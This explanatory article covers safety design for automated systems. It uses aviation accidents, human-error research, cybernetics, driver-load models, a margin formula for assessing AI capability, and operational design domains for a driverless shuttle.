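# Matching an automated system to its environment and designing for human error

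## Two questions to ask of an automated system

Automation is the use of machines or computer programs to do work that people would otherwise do, from holding a chemical process at a steady temperature to landing an aircraft. To judge whether an automated system is safe, designers compare what it can do with what its surroundings require. If a person operates or supervises the system, they also check whether the design survives the mistakes people are known to make. Wartime aviation psychologists, process-control engineers, vehicle designers and people who test AI models developed versions of this approach separately and described them in different terms, and no single standard defines it. Two aviation cases, fifty years apart, show why designers make each check.

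### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard landed at Warsaw as a storm front crossed the airport. It ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. One of the two pilots and one passenger died. The official Polish report, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), found that the aircraft had been in working order.

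An A320 slows down on the runway using ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wing and destroy its lift), engine reversers (which direct thrust forwards) and wheel brakes. Spoilers or reversers that opened fully in flight could cause a crash, so both worked only when sensors indicated a landing. The spoilers rose if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each leg, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers worked only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The wheel brakes depended only on wheel speed.

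An ordinary landing meets these conditions almost at once. At Warsaw, earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind along the flight path. Under Lufthansa's manual, crews were to add up to 20 knots to their approach speed in that case if the runway was long enough, and this crew added the full 20. The tower had reported a wind from ahead and to the right, but by touchdown the front had turned it into a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind, and the right wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway with the wing still carrying much of the weight. The left leg registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then, the pilots pressed the brakes and moved the reverser levers to full without result, and they had no way to override the lock. When the spoilers and reversers came free,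 1,275 metres of runway remained. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds later, but the tyres were probably aquaplaning, or riding on a film of water.

The aircraft's manual listed a total landing distance of 1,964 metres for a runway under 6 mm of water with a 10-knot tailwind. Warsaw's runway was 2,800 metres long. The manual had no figures for stronger tailwinds.

The Commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes. A cockpit display showed the tailwind, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. But the Commission also found that the braking design had limited what the crew could do, and it asked Airbus to study an emergency override. Harper, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, saw no design flaw. He argued that the system was right to wait until the weight had settled, because uneven braking at high speed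 can throw an aircraft off the side of a runway and the crew may still need to take off again. Harper was working partly from memory, and his defence relies on the wheel brakes, which by the Commission's description did not depend on weight. Even so, his more general point holds: a system can follow its own rules correctly and still have an accident if the environment disturbs it more than those rules assume.

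The A320's logic worked as specified, and the specification suited a landing with weight on both legs. Asking whether the system can do what this environment requires is therefore more useful than arguing over whether its logic was "correct".

### The wheel and flap controls

Alphonse Chapanis joined the US Army Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio in 1942 and was the first psychologist to work there, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Alphonse Chapanis*. In 1943 he began to investigate why pilots and copilots of the P-47, B-17 and B-25 warplanes frequently retracted the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. Flaps are hinged surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed.

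Roscoe (1997) recounts in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* that Chapanis found the wheel and flap controls side by side, in most cases as identical toggle switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport, the controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never pulled up the wheels after landing. As a quick fix, mechanics attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to the end of the wheel control and a wedge-shaped end to the flap control. Crews of the modified aircraft stopped pulling up the wheels by mistake, and after the war the shaped controls became standard worldwide.

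Roscoe wrote half a century later, largely from recollection and correspondence, and he gives no counts, so his "never" and "stopped" may be too strong. The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) describes the confusion as rare rather than unknown in other types of aircraft. The comparison with the C-47 is still good evidence, because if carelessness or poor training had been the main cause, the error should have turned up in all types of aircraft, but it clustered in those whose controls were easy to confuse.

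Nothing in these aircraft had malfunctioned, and the pilots knew what they wanted to do. Chapanis's case raises a different question from the one about the environment: does a system that includes a person survive the errors that person will predictably make?

### Competence, demand and error

Both questions depend on counting the person as part of the system. Chapanis, Garner and colleagues (1947) told naval officers in *Lectures on Men and Machines* that their subject was "systems of people and things", and "system" has that sense here.

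*Competence* is what a system can reliably do under given conditions. *Demand* is what a task and its environment require of the human or machine performing it. The A320's braking logic could reliably recognise a landing with weight on both legs. The demand at Warsaw was to start braking a fast aircraft on a wet runway with a tailwind, while one leg still carried little weight. The *margin* is competence minus demand, measured on a common scale. A system's *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions in which it is designed to work.

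A *human in the loop* is a person whose action or approval the system needs, or who is expected to step in when it fails. The term covers people with quite different jobs, such as a pilot who moves a flap lever and a plant operator who watches a steady dial all night in case an alarm sounds.

A *predictable error* is one that designers can foresee from the task, the interface and known human limits, even if they don't know who will make it or when. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman thought human error was at least as predictable as electrical noise. His example was the Soviet probe Phobos 1, lost on its way to Mars in 1988. A ground controller had left one letter out of a series of commands. The faulty code triggered a test sequence meant only for use on the ground, and the probe began to tumble and never recovered. Norman pointed out that if radio interference had corrupted the same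 message, everyone would have blamed the designers for leaving out the error-correcting codes that are standard in communications. Some patterns of error also hold across different machines. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied a 1947 classification of military pilots' errors to driving and computer use. The categories for errors in using controls carried over well, though those for misreading instruments were less transferable.

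Norman wanted designers to respond to such an incident by changing the system, "either to eliminate the situation or at least to minimize the impact". The first aim is to *prevent* errors by making them less likely, as the shaped knobs did. The second is *error tolerance*, which means that a predictable error can happen but is caught, undone or made harmless before it does damage.

Time's *Right Pew, Wrong Church* reported an accident at Shannon Airport in Ireland. A Pan American Constellation was taxiing in after a routine landing when the pilot called for flaps up. The copilot, who had flown many hours in DC-4s, reached down and pulled the lever where a DC-4 has its flap lever. In a Constellation, the lever in that position works the landing gear. The aircraft dropped seven feet onto the runway and was beyond repair, though nobody was hurt. Prevention failed because the layout made this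 error likely for a pilot used to DC-4s, and tolerance failed because the safety lock meant to keep the wheels down on the ground did not work.

Feedback can also make a system tolerant of errors. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) noted that people controlling a process by hand often see the results of an action within seconds and correct their own errors. People setting up automatic equipment make the same types of error but may not get this feedback. She advised designers to make mechanical or computerised checks test the effect of an action and leave the operator free to choose how to achieve it, except where a fixed sequence matters.

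Designing a system to tolerate human error has a drawback, as the Warsaw accident shows. The A320's lock made it harmless for pilots to select reversers or spoilers too early, while still in the air. But the lock relied on a particular indication that the aircraft was on the ground. At Warsaw that indication came late, so the lock stopped the pilots from deploying the reversers and spoilers when they were right to do so.

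### Skill, rule and knowledge

The errors a designer should expect depend on how the person is working at the time. The most widely used classification of these ways of working comes from the engineer Jens Rasmussen. He worked at a Danish atomic energy laboratory, designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians trace faults in electronic circuits, according to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026). His *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguished three levels of behaviour.

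*Skill-based* behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control once a person has formed an intention. A cyclist, for example, may think "careful, the road is slippery", but does not work out each movement of the handlebars and could not describe those movements if asked.

In *rule-based* behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored procedure, as a cook does with a recipe. The rule may come from experience, instruction or earlier problem-solving. People can usually say what rule they are following, though they may not know why it works.

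People use *knowledge-based* behaviour when no rule fits the situation. They must state a goal, form a mental model of how the thing works, and test possible plans against that model or by trial and error. For example, if a lamp stays dark after someone changes the bulb, they might start reasoning about the socket, the fuse and the wiring.

The same instrument can serve all three. Rasmussen's example is a flowmeter on a control panel. An operator holding the needle at a set point reads it as a continuous signal and tracks it. Another operator reads it as a sign of which rule to apply. If the valve is open and the needle is off its mark, the operator adjusts the flow; if the valve is closed and the needle is not at zero, the operator recalibrates the meter. If the needle still shows flow after recalibration, neither rule applies. The operator then has to treat the reading as information about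 the physical plant, and may work out that a valve is leaking.

That last shift is hard to make. Rasmussen quotes operators from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, who told Congress that they had used the emergency procedures to interpret their gauges, and that the procedures covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. One operator said the crew was still trying to decide which procedure to follow, when nobody had written one for what was happening.

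The levels overlap, and people move between them as their training and attention change, but the distinction is still useful for design. Chapanis's pilots made their errors at the skill level, where changing the shape of a knob helped much more than a lecture on vigilance would have. The Warsaw crew applied a rule, adding speed for windshear, and then had nine seconds to find out why the brakes weren't working, which is very little time to reason from first principles. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen later argued that displays should not force people to work at a higher level than the task demands.

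### Why the questions belong together

Engineers cannot easily assess a machine against its environment and leave the human operator to psychologists, because a person usually has to do what the machine can't. Bainbridge, who wrote about process plants with some examples from the flight deck, observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that operator the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. The result can be an arbitrary collection of duties, with little thought given to supporting them.

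Aviation certification had the same division of labour built into its arithmetic. Harper reconstructs the reasoning behind a European advisory document on large aircraft. Fatal accidents happened about once in a million flying hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. If a new type has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause such an accident, each may occur with a probability of at most

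(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flying hour.

The figure covers faults inside the machinery. Weather, misjudgement and other interactions between the aircraft and its environment fall in the other nine-tenths, and Harper objects that this assumes a pilot handles all of them. Once automatic systems generate commands themselves, they can cause kinds of accidents that previously only people could cause, and the derivation of the one-in-a-billion target did not account for these.

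Bainbridge argues that the person left with the remaining work is also worse placed to do it than someone who had been doing the whole job. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect and set the process swinging. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by handling it. Those who ran manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas someone called in by an alarm starts with almost no idea of its state and often has little time. And a takeover tends to come when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Her paper supports the argument with scattered studies and has no experiment of its own, but a designer can check each step for a particular system.

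Designers can automate the tasks they can specify, which are mostly routine. This leaves the operator with a disproportionate share of unforeseen situations. These require knowledge-based behaviour, the slowest of Rasmussen's levels and the one operators now practise least in their daily work. Written procedures cannot cover every case, so the operator must handle the rest. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

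One response is to have machines monitor people, who are poor watchkeepers and tend to forget. Roscoe describes this idea as "once radical" and calls it a cornerstone of modern system design. The safety lock on the Constellation was a small example. But a machine that monitors a person must also be able to recognise the situation it is in, as the A320's landing logic had to, so designers have to compare the monitor with its environment too. By Bainbridge's reasoning, the most successful automated systems may also need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

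## Comparing competence with demand

After an accident like the one at Warsaw, it is easy to see that the environment demanded more than the system could do. To see this beforehand, designers need a way to compare demand with competence. Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, compared them in the 1950s by counting. Ray Fuller, a traffic psychologist, did so in 2000 by asking when drivers lose control, and researchers who test AI models now express the difference as a number.

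### Counting disturbances and responses

Cybernetics is the study of control in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) described control as a game. The environment moves first by producing a disturbance. The regulator, which is whatever does the controlling, then observes the disturbance and chooses a response. A table lists the outcome of each pair of disturbance and response. The regulator must keep the outcome acceptable whatever the disturbance.

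Ashby called the number of distinguishable elements in a set its *variety*. Suppose any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. With eight possible disturbances and two responses, a regulator can narrow the outcomes to four at best (8 ÷ 2 = 4). It would need eight responses to hold the outcome constant. If variety is counted in bits (logarithms to base 2), the division becomes a subtraction, so 3 bits of disturbance less 1 bit of response leaves 2 bits of outcome.

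Ashby named this the *law of requisite variety* and summed it up as "only variety can destroy variety". Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a more general form:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances and V(R) is the variety of the responses. V(E) is the variety that remains in whatever has to stay steady, such as the temperature of a room. K is buffering, the variety that a system absorbs without responding, as when thick walls reduce the effect of the weather on the room.

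People often quote the law in a stronger form, in which a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects that version because it leaves out K. Its counterexample is a bacterium that can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

The law gives designers a simple way to find out that a system cannot work. They list the situations that call for different responses and check whether the system can respond differently to each. The A320's landing logic kept the reversers locked both when the aircraft was still in the air and when it was rolling along a runway with one leg lightly loaded, so stronger reversers would not have helped.

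Passing this check proves much less than failing it. Ashby assumes that the regulator can always identify the disturbance it faces, which real sensors can't guarantee. Counting disturbances and responses also gives a breeze the same weight as a gale, and it leaves out how reliably the system carries out each response. The list of disturbances has no natural end. Principia Cybernetica Web concludes that a system should have as much internal variety as possible. A designer can also reduce V(D) by restricting the system to a stated operational design domain.

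### When drivers lose control

Fuller's *task-capability interface model* compares the demands of driving with the driver's *capability*, which is what they can do at that moment. The driver's competence sets the upper limit on capability. It depends on physical limits such as reaction time, and on knowledge and skill gained through training and experience. Fatigue, alcohol, strong emotion and lack of motivation reduce capability below that limit. A licence is evidence of what someone could do on the day of the test, but they may be able to do much less at the end of a night shift.

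The demand of driving depends on the road, the weather, the vehicle, other road users, and the driver's own speed and position. As demand approaches the driver's capability, performance suffers, and when demand exceeds capability, the driver loses control. A crash doesn't always follow, because someone else may brake or swerve in time. Fuller's diagram labels this outcome a "lucky escape". Crash counts therefore understate how often drivers get into situations they can't handle.

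Ashby's regulator cannot choose the disturbances it faces, but a driver can make the task easier by slowing down. Fuller (2005), in *Towards a General Theory of Driver Behaviour*, argued that drivers keep the difficulty of the task within a range they accept, mainly by choosing their speed. He had expected difficulty to be entirely separate from risk, but people's ratings of how risky a situation felt followed their ratings of difficulty almost perfectly and diverged from their estimates of the chance of a collision. If this is right, drivers may have little sense of dangers that do not make driving feel hard.

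*Task-Difficulty Homeostasis in Car Following Models* cites an estimate that inattention, from a second task or from drowsiness, contributes to almost half of all crashes and near-crashes. Yet most moments of distraction end harmlessly, partly because drivers compensate by slowing down or pausing a conversation. *Examination of the Effect of Task Complexity and Coping Capacity* found that crashes became more likely as the driving task grew more complex. Compensation depends on judging the difficulty correctly, and *The Conditions for Inappropriate High Speed* (Department for Transport, 2009), a British review of research, concluded that inexperienced drivers were the most likely to underestimate it.

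The weakness of Fuller's model is that it can explain any crash after the event, because under the model a driver loses control only when demand exceeds capability. To predict anything, researchers have to measure demand and capability separately, before they know how the trip ended.

### A formula for the margin

A measurement of competence has to include the conditions under which it holds. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) starts from a systems engineering definition of a capability as the potential to perform an action for a given duration, in specified operating conditions and at a specified level of performance. By this definition, "the car can follow a lane" is incomplete because it omits the duration, the conditions and the level of performance.

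Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, explain the measurement itself with a high jumper. Knowing that an athlete has cleared 85% of attempts is of little use without knowing where the bar was. Knowing that the athlete reliably clears two metres and fails above that allows a prediction for any height. For AI models, they calculate a margin for each ability that a task requires:

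m = c − λd

- *m* is the margin for one ability on one task.
- *c* is the system's competence in that ability. It is the natural logarithm of an underlying capability, θ, which is always positive.
- *d* is the task's demand for that ability, from 0 (the task does not need it) to 5 (the task needs a very high level of it).
- *λ* (lambda) sets how much harder each level of demand is than the one below. A step up multiplies the difficulty by e^λ, which is about 2.7 when λ = 1.

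Both terms are logarithms, so the margin is the logarithm of capability divided by difficulty. At a margin of 0, the two are equal. At a margin of 2, the capability is about 7.4 times the difficulty, and at −2 it is about a seventh of it. An ability with a demand of 0 drops out of the calculation.

Some traffic researchers use the ratio directly. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) divides the total demand on a driver by the driver's capacity and calls the result saturation. A saturation above 1, like a margin below 0, means that demand exceeds capacity.

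To get from margins to a chance of success, Prunty and colleagues combine the margins into a single number M, add an intercept α (alpha), and apply the logistic function:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + M))

The intercept α moves the whole curve up or down. When α = 0, a combined margin of 0 gives an even chance of success, and a lower margin makes failure more likely than success. With any other intercept, the chance is even at a different margin.

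Setting λ = 1 is a convention. One system's test results are not enough to distinguish steeper steps in difficulty from a more stretched-out scale of competence, so Prunty and colleagues fixed the steps and estimated the competences.

The logistic curve also shows how far this method is from the targets of aviation certification. For the probability of failure to be one in a billion, α + M has to be about 20.7. If the intercept α is 0, capability would have to be a billion times the difficulty, and no practical number of test questions could establish that. The formula can help to screen out unsuitable systems, but it can't certify that a system meets such a target.

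### Combining the margins

Most tasks need several abilities at once, and the verdict can depend on how the margins are combined. For a task that needs K abilities, there are three common rules:

- *Average:* M = (m₁ + … + m_K) ÷ K. A strength in one ability offsets a weakness in another.
- *Minimum:* M = the smallest of the margins. The weakest ability decides.
- *Soft minimum:* M = −(1/τ) × ln[(e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τm_K)) ÷ K]. This lies between the average and the minimum.

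In the soft minimum, a shortfall dominates the sum because e^(−τm) is large when the margin m is negative and small when it is positive. The setting τ (tau) controls how strongly the shortfall dominates. The rule approaches the average as τ approaches 0 and the minimum as τ grows.

Suppose a driverless car comes to a junction where a police officer is directing traffic. The car has to hold its lane, keep its distance from the vehicle in front and read the officer's hand signals. Its competences are 4, 3.5 and 1, and the junction's demands are 2, 2 and 3. With λ = 1, the margins are 2, 1.5 and −2. The car is comfortable with the first two tasks and well short on the hand signals. With an intercept of 0, the rules give very different answers:

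| Rule | Combined margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (2 + 1.5 − 2) ÷ 3 = 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | −ln[(0.14 + 0.22 + 7.39) ÷ 3] = −0.95 | 0.28 |
| Minimum | −2 | 0.12 |

Averaging makes the car look more likely than not to get through. But excellent lane-keeping does nothing to help it understand a raised hand.

For a safety-critical task, the minimum is the better default, partly because the abilities such a task needs often can't replace one another. Too strict a minimum also does less harm than too lenient an average, since the operator loses some use of a system that would have coped, but nobody may be hurt as a result of relying on one that can't. Averaging suits tasks in which one ability can make up for another. Prunty and colleagues give the example of a person who makes up for a poor memory for future tasks by planning in a structured way. Their example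 of a bottleneck is a person with excellent spatial reasoning who has never learned the actions involved in driving. A designer who wants to rely on one ability making up for another should have test results showing that this happens on the task in question.

The soft minimum is an attractive compromise, but it divides by the number of abilities, so a long list of easy requirements can reduce the effect of a serious shortfall, which matters for safety. An assessor could improve the car's score just by adding things it does well to the list. For example, if the junction required ten abilities, nine with a margin of 2 and one with a margin of −2, the soft minimum at τ = 1 would give a 0.54 chance of success, while the minimum would give 0.12.

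Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 for a statistical reason. They simulated test results for 20 artificial systems with known competences and checked how well the method recovered those competences. For the worst-recovered ability, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.61 under averaging, 0.76 at τ = 1 and 0.72 at τ = 2. However, the simulation and the recovery used the same combining rule, so the exercise could not show how abilities combine in real tasks, and they leave that question open.

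Even the minimum can be too optimistic, because it counts only the weakest ability and ignores the chance that another fails. If the car needs all three abilities and they fail independently, its chance of success is 0.88 × 0.82 × 0.12, or about 0.09, compared with the minimum of 0.12. The gap grows with the number of abilities. For a system with ten essential abilities, each with a margin of 3, the minimum gives a 0.95 chance of success, while multiplying gives 0.62. The minimum therefore works well for rejecting a system, since a negative margin on any essential ability is reason enough, but a system that passes still needs an estimate of how often the whole task fails.

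### Three objections

Competence and demand may not share a scale, though sometimes they plainly do. At Warsaw, the runway was 836 metres longer than the landing distance in the A320's manual, so the margin could be stated in metres. But nobody had given the crew a figure for the tailwind they actually met.

Mental abilities are harder to compare with demands. Prunty and colleagues measure both with the same test questions: raters grade how demanding each question is, and a system's competence depends on the level of demand at which it starts to fail. This ties the scale to observed success, but only loosely in places. A demand of 4 for working memory is not equivalent to a demand of 4 for understanding other people's beliefs, though any rule that combines margins treats them alike. A system's overall level is also meaningful only relative to the other systems in the same analysis, so a competence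 of 4 in one study can't be compared with a 4 in another. For real jobs, they had no demand levels and instead asked employees which abilities mattered most, which lets them rank systems but not calculate margins. People also grade a task by what it would require of a person, while an AI model may do it differently. For example, a programmer relies heavily on planning, while a model may get by on matching patterns.

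Other scales depend even more on their designer's choices. Lynch (2011), in *Implementation and Sensitivity Analysis of a Task-Capability Interface Model*, built a version of Fuller's model that estimates a driver's capability from sleepiness and the demand from rainfall and relative speed, then subtracts one from the other. Sixteen settings define what counts as "sleepy", "heavy rain" and so on, and four of them had a significant effect on the result. Capability and demand were close in a large share of the possible situations. When a scale relies on judgement, a difference near zero should count as unknown, and a large shortfall is more trustworthy if it remains after reasonable changes to the settings.

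*Demand can depend on what the system does.* Fuller's model includes this dependence. In *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions*, demand rises with speed and falls with distance from the vehicle ahead. *From Concept to Representation*, which uses an AI model to estimate a driver's capability and the demands of the task, also counts the manoeuvre the driver intends to make. A single figure for a road's demand would therefore be misleading.

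The remedy is to calculate the margin for each available action. A car whose margin is negative at 100 km/h may have a positive one at 60 km/h. The designer then needs to know whether any available action has a positive margin, and whether the system will choose it. An inexperienced driver who underestimates the difficulty may not choose a safe speed even when one is available. An action can also lower demand in one phase and raise it in the next, as when the Warsaw crew's extra speed made the approach safer but the landing harder.

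Competence can change along with demand. *A generic multi-level framework for microscopic traffic simulation* (van Lint and Calvert, 2018) describes simulated drivers who may become less aware of their surroundings when total demand exceeds their capacity, so they react more slowly and anticipate less well. They may then compensate, for example by slowing down. Because an overloaded driver can get worse at the task just as it becomes too hard, subtracting a fixed competence from the demand would understate the problem. The simulations also show how hard it is to infer the psychological mechanism from drivers' behaviour, since several different mechanisms produced the same pattern of congestion when drivers were distracted by something at the roadside.

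*An average margin can hide rare, severe conditions.* This problem is separate from averaging over abilities, so taking the minimum across abilities for each task doesn't solve it. Suppose a system has a margin of 5 on 99% of its tasks and −3 on the remaining 1%, which it performs in storms. The average margin is 4.92, which corresponds to a failure rate of 0.7%, but the true rate is 1.6%. The system fails 95% of the time in storms, and these failures make up about 59% of the total. If a failure in a storm does a hundred times as much harm as one in good weather, storms account for more than 99% of the expected harm.

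Designers can avoid this by calculating the chance of failure separately for each condition, then weighting it by how often the condition occurs and how much damage a failure would do. Where a failure could kill someone, they can also require a positive margin in every condition, however rare. That requirement only makes sense for a stated set of conditions, because otherwise someone could always think of a storm that defeats the system, and no system would pass.

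### Why a level of automation does not answer the question

Engineers often describe an automated system by its level of automation. The best-known scale for cars, from the engineering society SAE International, runs from 0, where the driver does all the driving, to 5, where the system can drive wherever a person could. A higher level does not necessarily mean that a system is more capable or safer.

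Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues (2018), in *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design*, object that such charts are largely subjective, because they rest on verbal descriptions that people interpret differently. They propose a formula instead:

autonomy = independence × (1 − e^(−complexity ÷ benchmark))

Independence runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the initiative in a task comes from the system rather than from people or other machines. Complexity is, in the simplest case, the number of ways the system could carry out the task. The benchmark reflects what counts as complex at the time. A washing machine and a robot vacuum cleaner may be equally independent, but the washing machine follows a fixed programme while the vacuum cleaner has to find its way around the furniture. If both have an independence of 0.9, and their complexities are 0.1 and 2 times the benchmark (figures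 chosen for illustration), their autonomy is 0.09 and 0.78.

The formula is useful because it makes autonomy a property of both a system and a task, so the same car can have one value for driving and another for parking. Beernaert and colleagues deliberately leave out performance and assume that every system they assess already works satisfactorily. They point out that anyone can make a system highly autonomous by giving it vast freedom and cutting off all outside help. Most systems would then fail. In the terms used here, complexity is close to demand, and independence describes who has to meet that demand. The formula doesn't include competence, so it can't be used to calculate a margin.

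The SAE levels have the same gap. A shuttle that circles a fenced campus at walking pace and a taxi that drives itself through a city centre can both be Level 4, meaning the system drives within its operational design domain without a person ready to take over. The label doesn't show how demanding that domain is or how well the system copes with it. The level also stays the same when the weather changes the margin, just as the A320's braking logic was as automated at Warsaw as on any ordinary landing.

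A task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Department of Defense, came to a similar view in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It reviewed studies that the department had funded on levels of autonomy, found them of little help to designers and urged the department to drop them. It argued that such scales focus attention on the computer rather than on what the computer and its operator achieve together. It also argued that they imply a system works at one level for a whole mission, although the division of work may change between phases. The task force wanted designers to decide which functions to give to the machine and which to the person at each stage of a mission, and to set out the trade-offs of each choice.

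Levels are still useful for showing who is supposed to do what. At SAE Level 2 the driver must supervise constantly, and at Level 3 the driver may look away but has to take over when asked. A designer can use this to work out whose competence needs assessing, and for which tasks. Those people also have to cope with the machine's behaviour. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of research on drivers taking over from automated cars, applies Fuller's model to the handover and lists the automation's features as a source of demand, along with the road, the traffic and the environment.

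## Describing the operating environment

Designers have to write down the operating conditions before they can require a positive margin in every one. They usually do this as an operational design domain (ODD), a term that began in car automation and has since spread to aircraft and farm machinery.

Engineers disagree about what an operational design domain (ODD) is. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, collected six published definitions from the self-driving field. One covers everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road, which describes the demands on the vehicle. Another is the domain over which the vehicle can operate safely, which describes its competence. Taken literally, this second definition makes it impossible to disprove that a vehicle is safe within its ODD, because any crash caused by the system would show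 that the vehicle had been outside it. SAE International defines an ODD as the conditions in which a driving system or one of its features is designed to function. This definition is more useful because it records what the designers intended, so someone can test whether they achieved it.

The conditions where a system is deployed, which the vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) calls the *target operational domain*, may not match its operational design domain (ODD). One ODD can suit several locations, but some of the evidence for safety is specific to each location. For example, a stretch of a route may have its own hazards, and HORIBA MIRA argues that a significant proportion of full-system testing should take place on the route itself.

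Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call the conditions at a given moment a *scene*, which consists of one value for each parameter in the ODD and the data from all the sensors. The Warsaw landing, with a tailwind stronger than any in the A320's manual, shows why a scene needs to be distinguished from the general conditions at a destination. An airline can discover before the first flight that its manual doesn't cover the weather at a destination, but someone or something has to monitor the wind to discover that a particular landing is outside the limits.

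### An example: an airport shuttle

Most ODDs sort conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and moving objects. The international standard ISO 34503 uses this breakdown, as does OpenODD, a format from the automotive standards association ASAM that people and computers can read. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenODD also requires a decision about how to treat conditions the ODD does not mention. *Restrictive* mode excludes them, while *permissive* mode includes them. The mode can be set for the whole ODD or for a single attribute.

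The following ODD is for a driverless shuttle that carries passengers between an airport terminal and its car parks. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Category | Condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Route | One mapped 2 km loop, without roadworks |
| Scenery | Gradient | At most 6% |
| Scenery | Surface | Dry or wet tarmac, water at most 3 mm deep, no ice or snow |
| Environment | Rain | At most 5 mm per hour |
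| Environment | Light at road level | At least 10 lux (a dimly lit street) |
| Environment | Visibility | At least 100 m |
| Environment | Wind gusts | At most 15 metres per second |
| Moving objects | Types | Pedestrians, cyclists, cars and buses |
| Moving objects | Speed of other vehicles | At most 30 km/h |
| Moving objects | Pedestrians within 20 m | At most 15 |

The shuttle travels at up to 20 km/h, and its operational design domain (ODD) is restrictive. Because nearly every limit is given in measurable units, testers can recreate conditions at the edge of the ODD and see how the shuttle performs.

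### Conditions that are dangerous only together

Even this tidy table can approve a situation in which the shuttle would hit someone. Suppose the shuttle takes half a second to react, then brakes at 3 metres per second squared on a dry road or 2 on a wet one. A 6% descent reduces either figure by about 0.6. Its stopping distance is

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate).

Suppose also that its sensors detect a pedestrian 25 metres away in good light, but only 12 metres away at 10 lux. The margin is then the detection distance minus the stopping distance, in metres:

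| Conditions at 20 km/h | Detects at | Stops in | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good light, dry, level | 25 | 7.9 | 17.1 |
| Dim, wet, level | 12 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Dim, dry, downhill | 12 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| Good light, wet, downhill | 25 | 13.7 | 11.3 |
| Dim, wet, downhill | 12 | 13.7 | −1.7 |

The shuttle can stop in time with any two of dim light, a wet road and a slope, but not with all three, even when each is within its own limit. A team that tested every pair would have missed this, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten conditions at three levels each make 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Once the designers know about the problem, they can add a joint limit, such as a maximum speed of 15 km/h when all three conditions are present. At that speed the shuttle would stop in 8.2 metres, even on a wet slope.

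Christensen and colleagues distinguish an ODD's *taxonomy*, which lists the parameters and their ranges, from its *ontology*, which describes how the parameters affect one another. The table above is only a taxonomy. Christensen and colleagues consider some of the relationships in an ontology almost impossible to define in advance, particularly where they depend on something as complex as the weather. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (April 2026), the research group WMG proposed changing the draft guidance on UN rules for automated driving to make clear that an ODD's attributes depend on one another, and so do their particular values.

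### Vague limits and missing conditions

"Heavy rain" is a poor limit because two engineers can disagree about whether the shuttle should be running in the same shower. Felske and colleagues point out that clear boundaries also let a manufacturer work out how much of the ODD its tests have covered.

A limit of 5 mm of rain per hour is better, but rainfall can still be the wrong thing to measure. Rain endangers the shuttle by making the road slippery and obscuring the sensors, so Osborne and Hawkins recommend monitoring friction and blocked sensors directly. Reliable equipment exists for both, whereas a forecast for one exact spot may come too late. Measuring friction would also detect spilled oil on a sunny day.

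Other conditions are left out of the ODD. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) found that an ODD does not define traffic behaviour, although the draft guidance referred to it as if the ODD covered it. The shuttle's table has the same gap. It limits the number of pedestrians but not how they behave, and people who wait at crossings are much easier to drive among than people running for a flight.

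A restrictive operational design domain (ODD) excludes every condition it doesn't list, but excluded conditions can still occur. For example, a runaway luggage trolley can roll into the path of an automated shuttle even if the ODD doesn't list it. Designers can promise not to start the shuttle when they foresee an unlisted condition. For conditions they can't foresee, the shuttle needs some way to respond to objects it can't identify.

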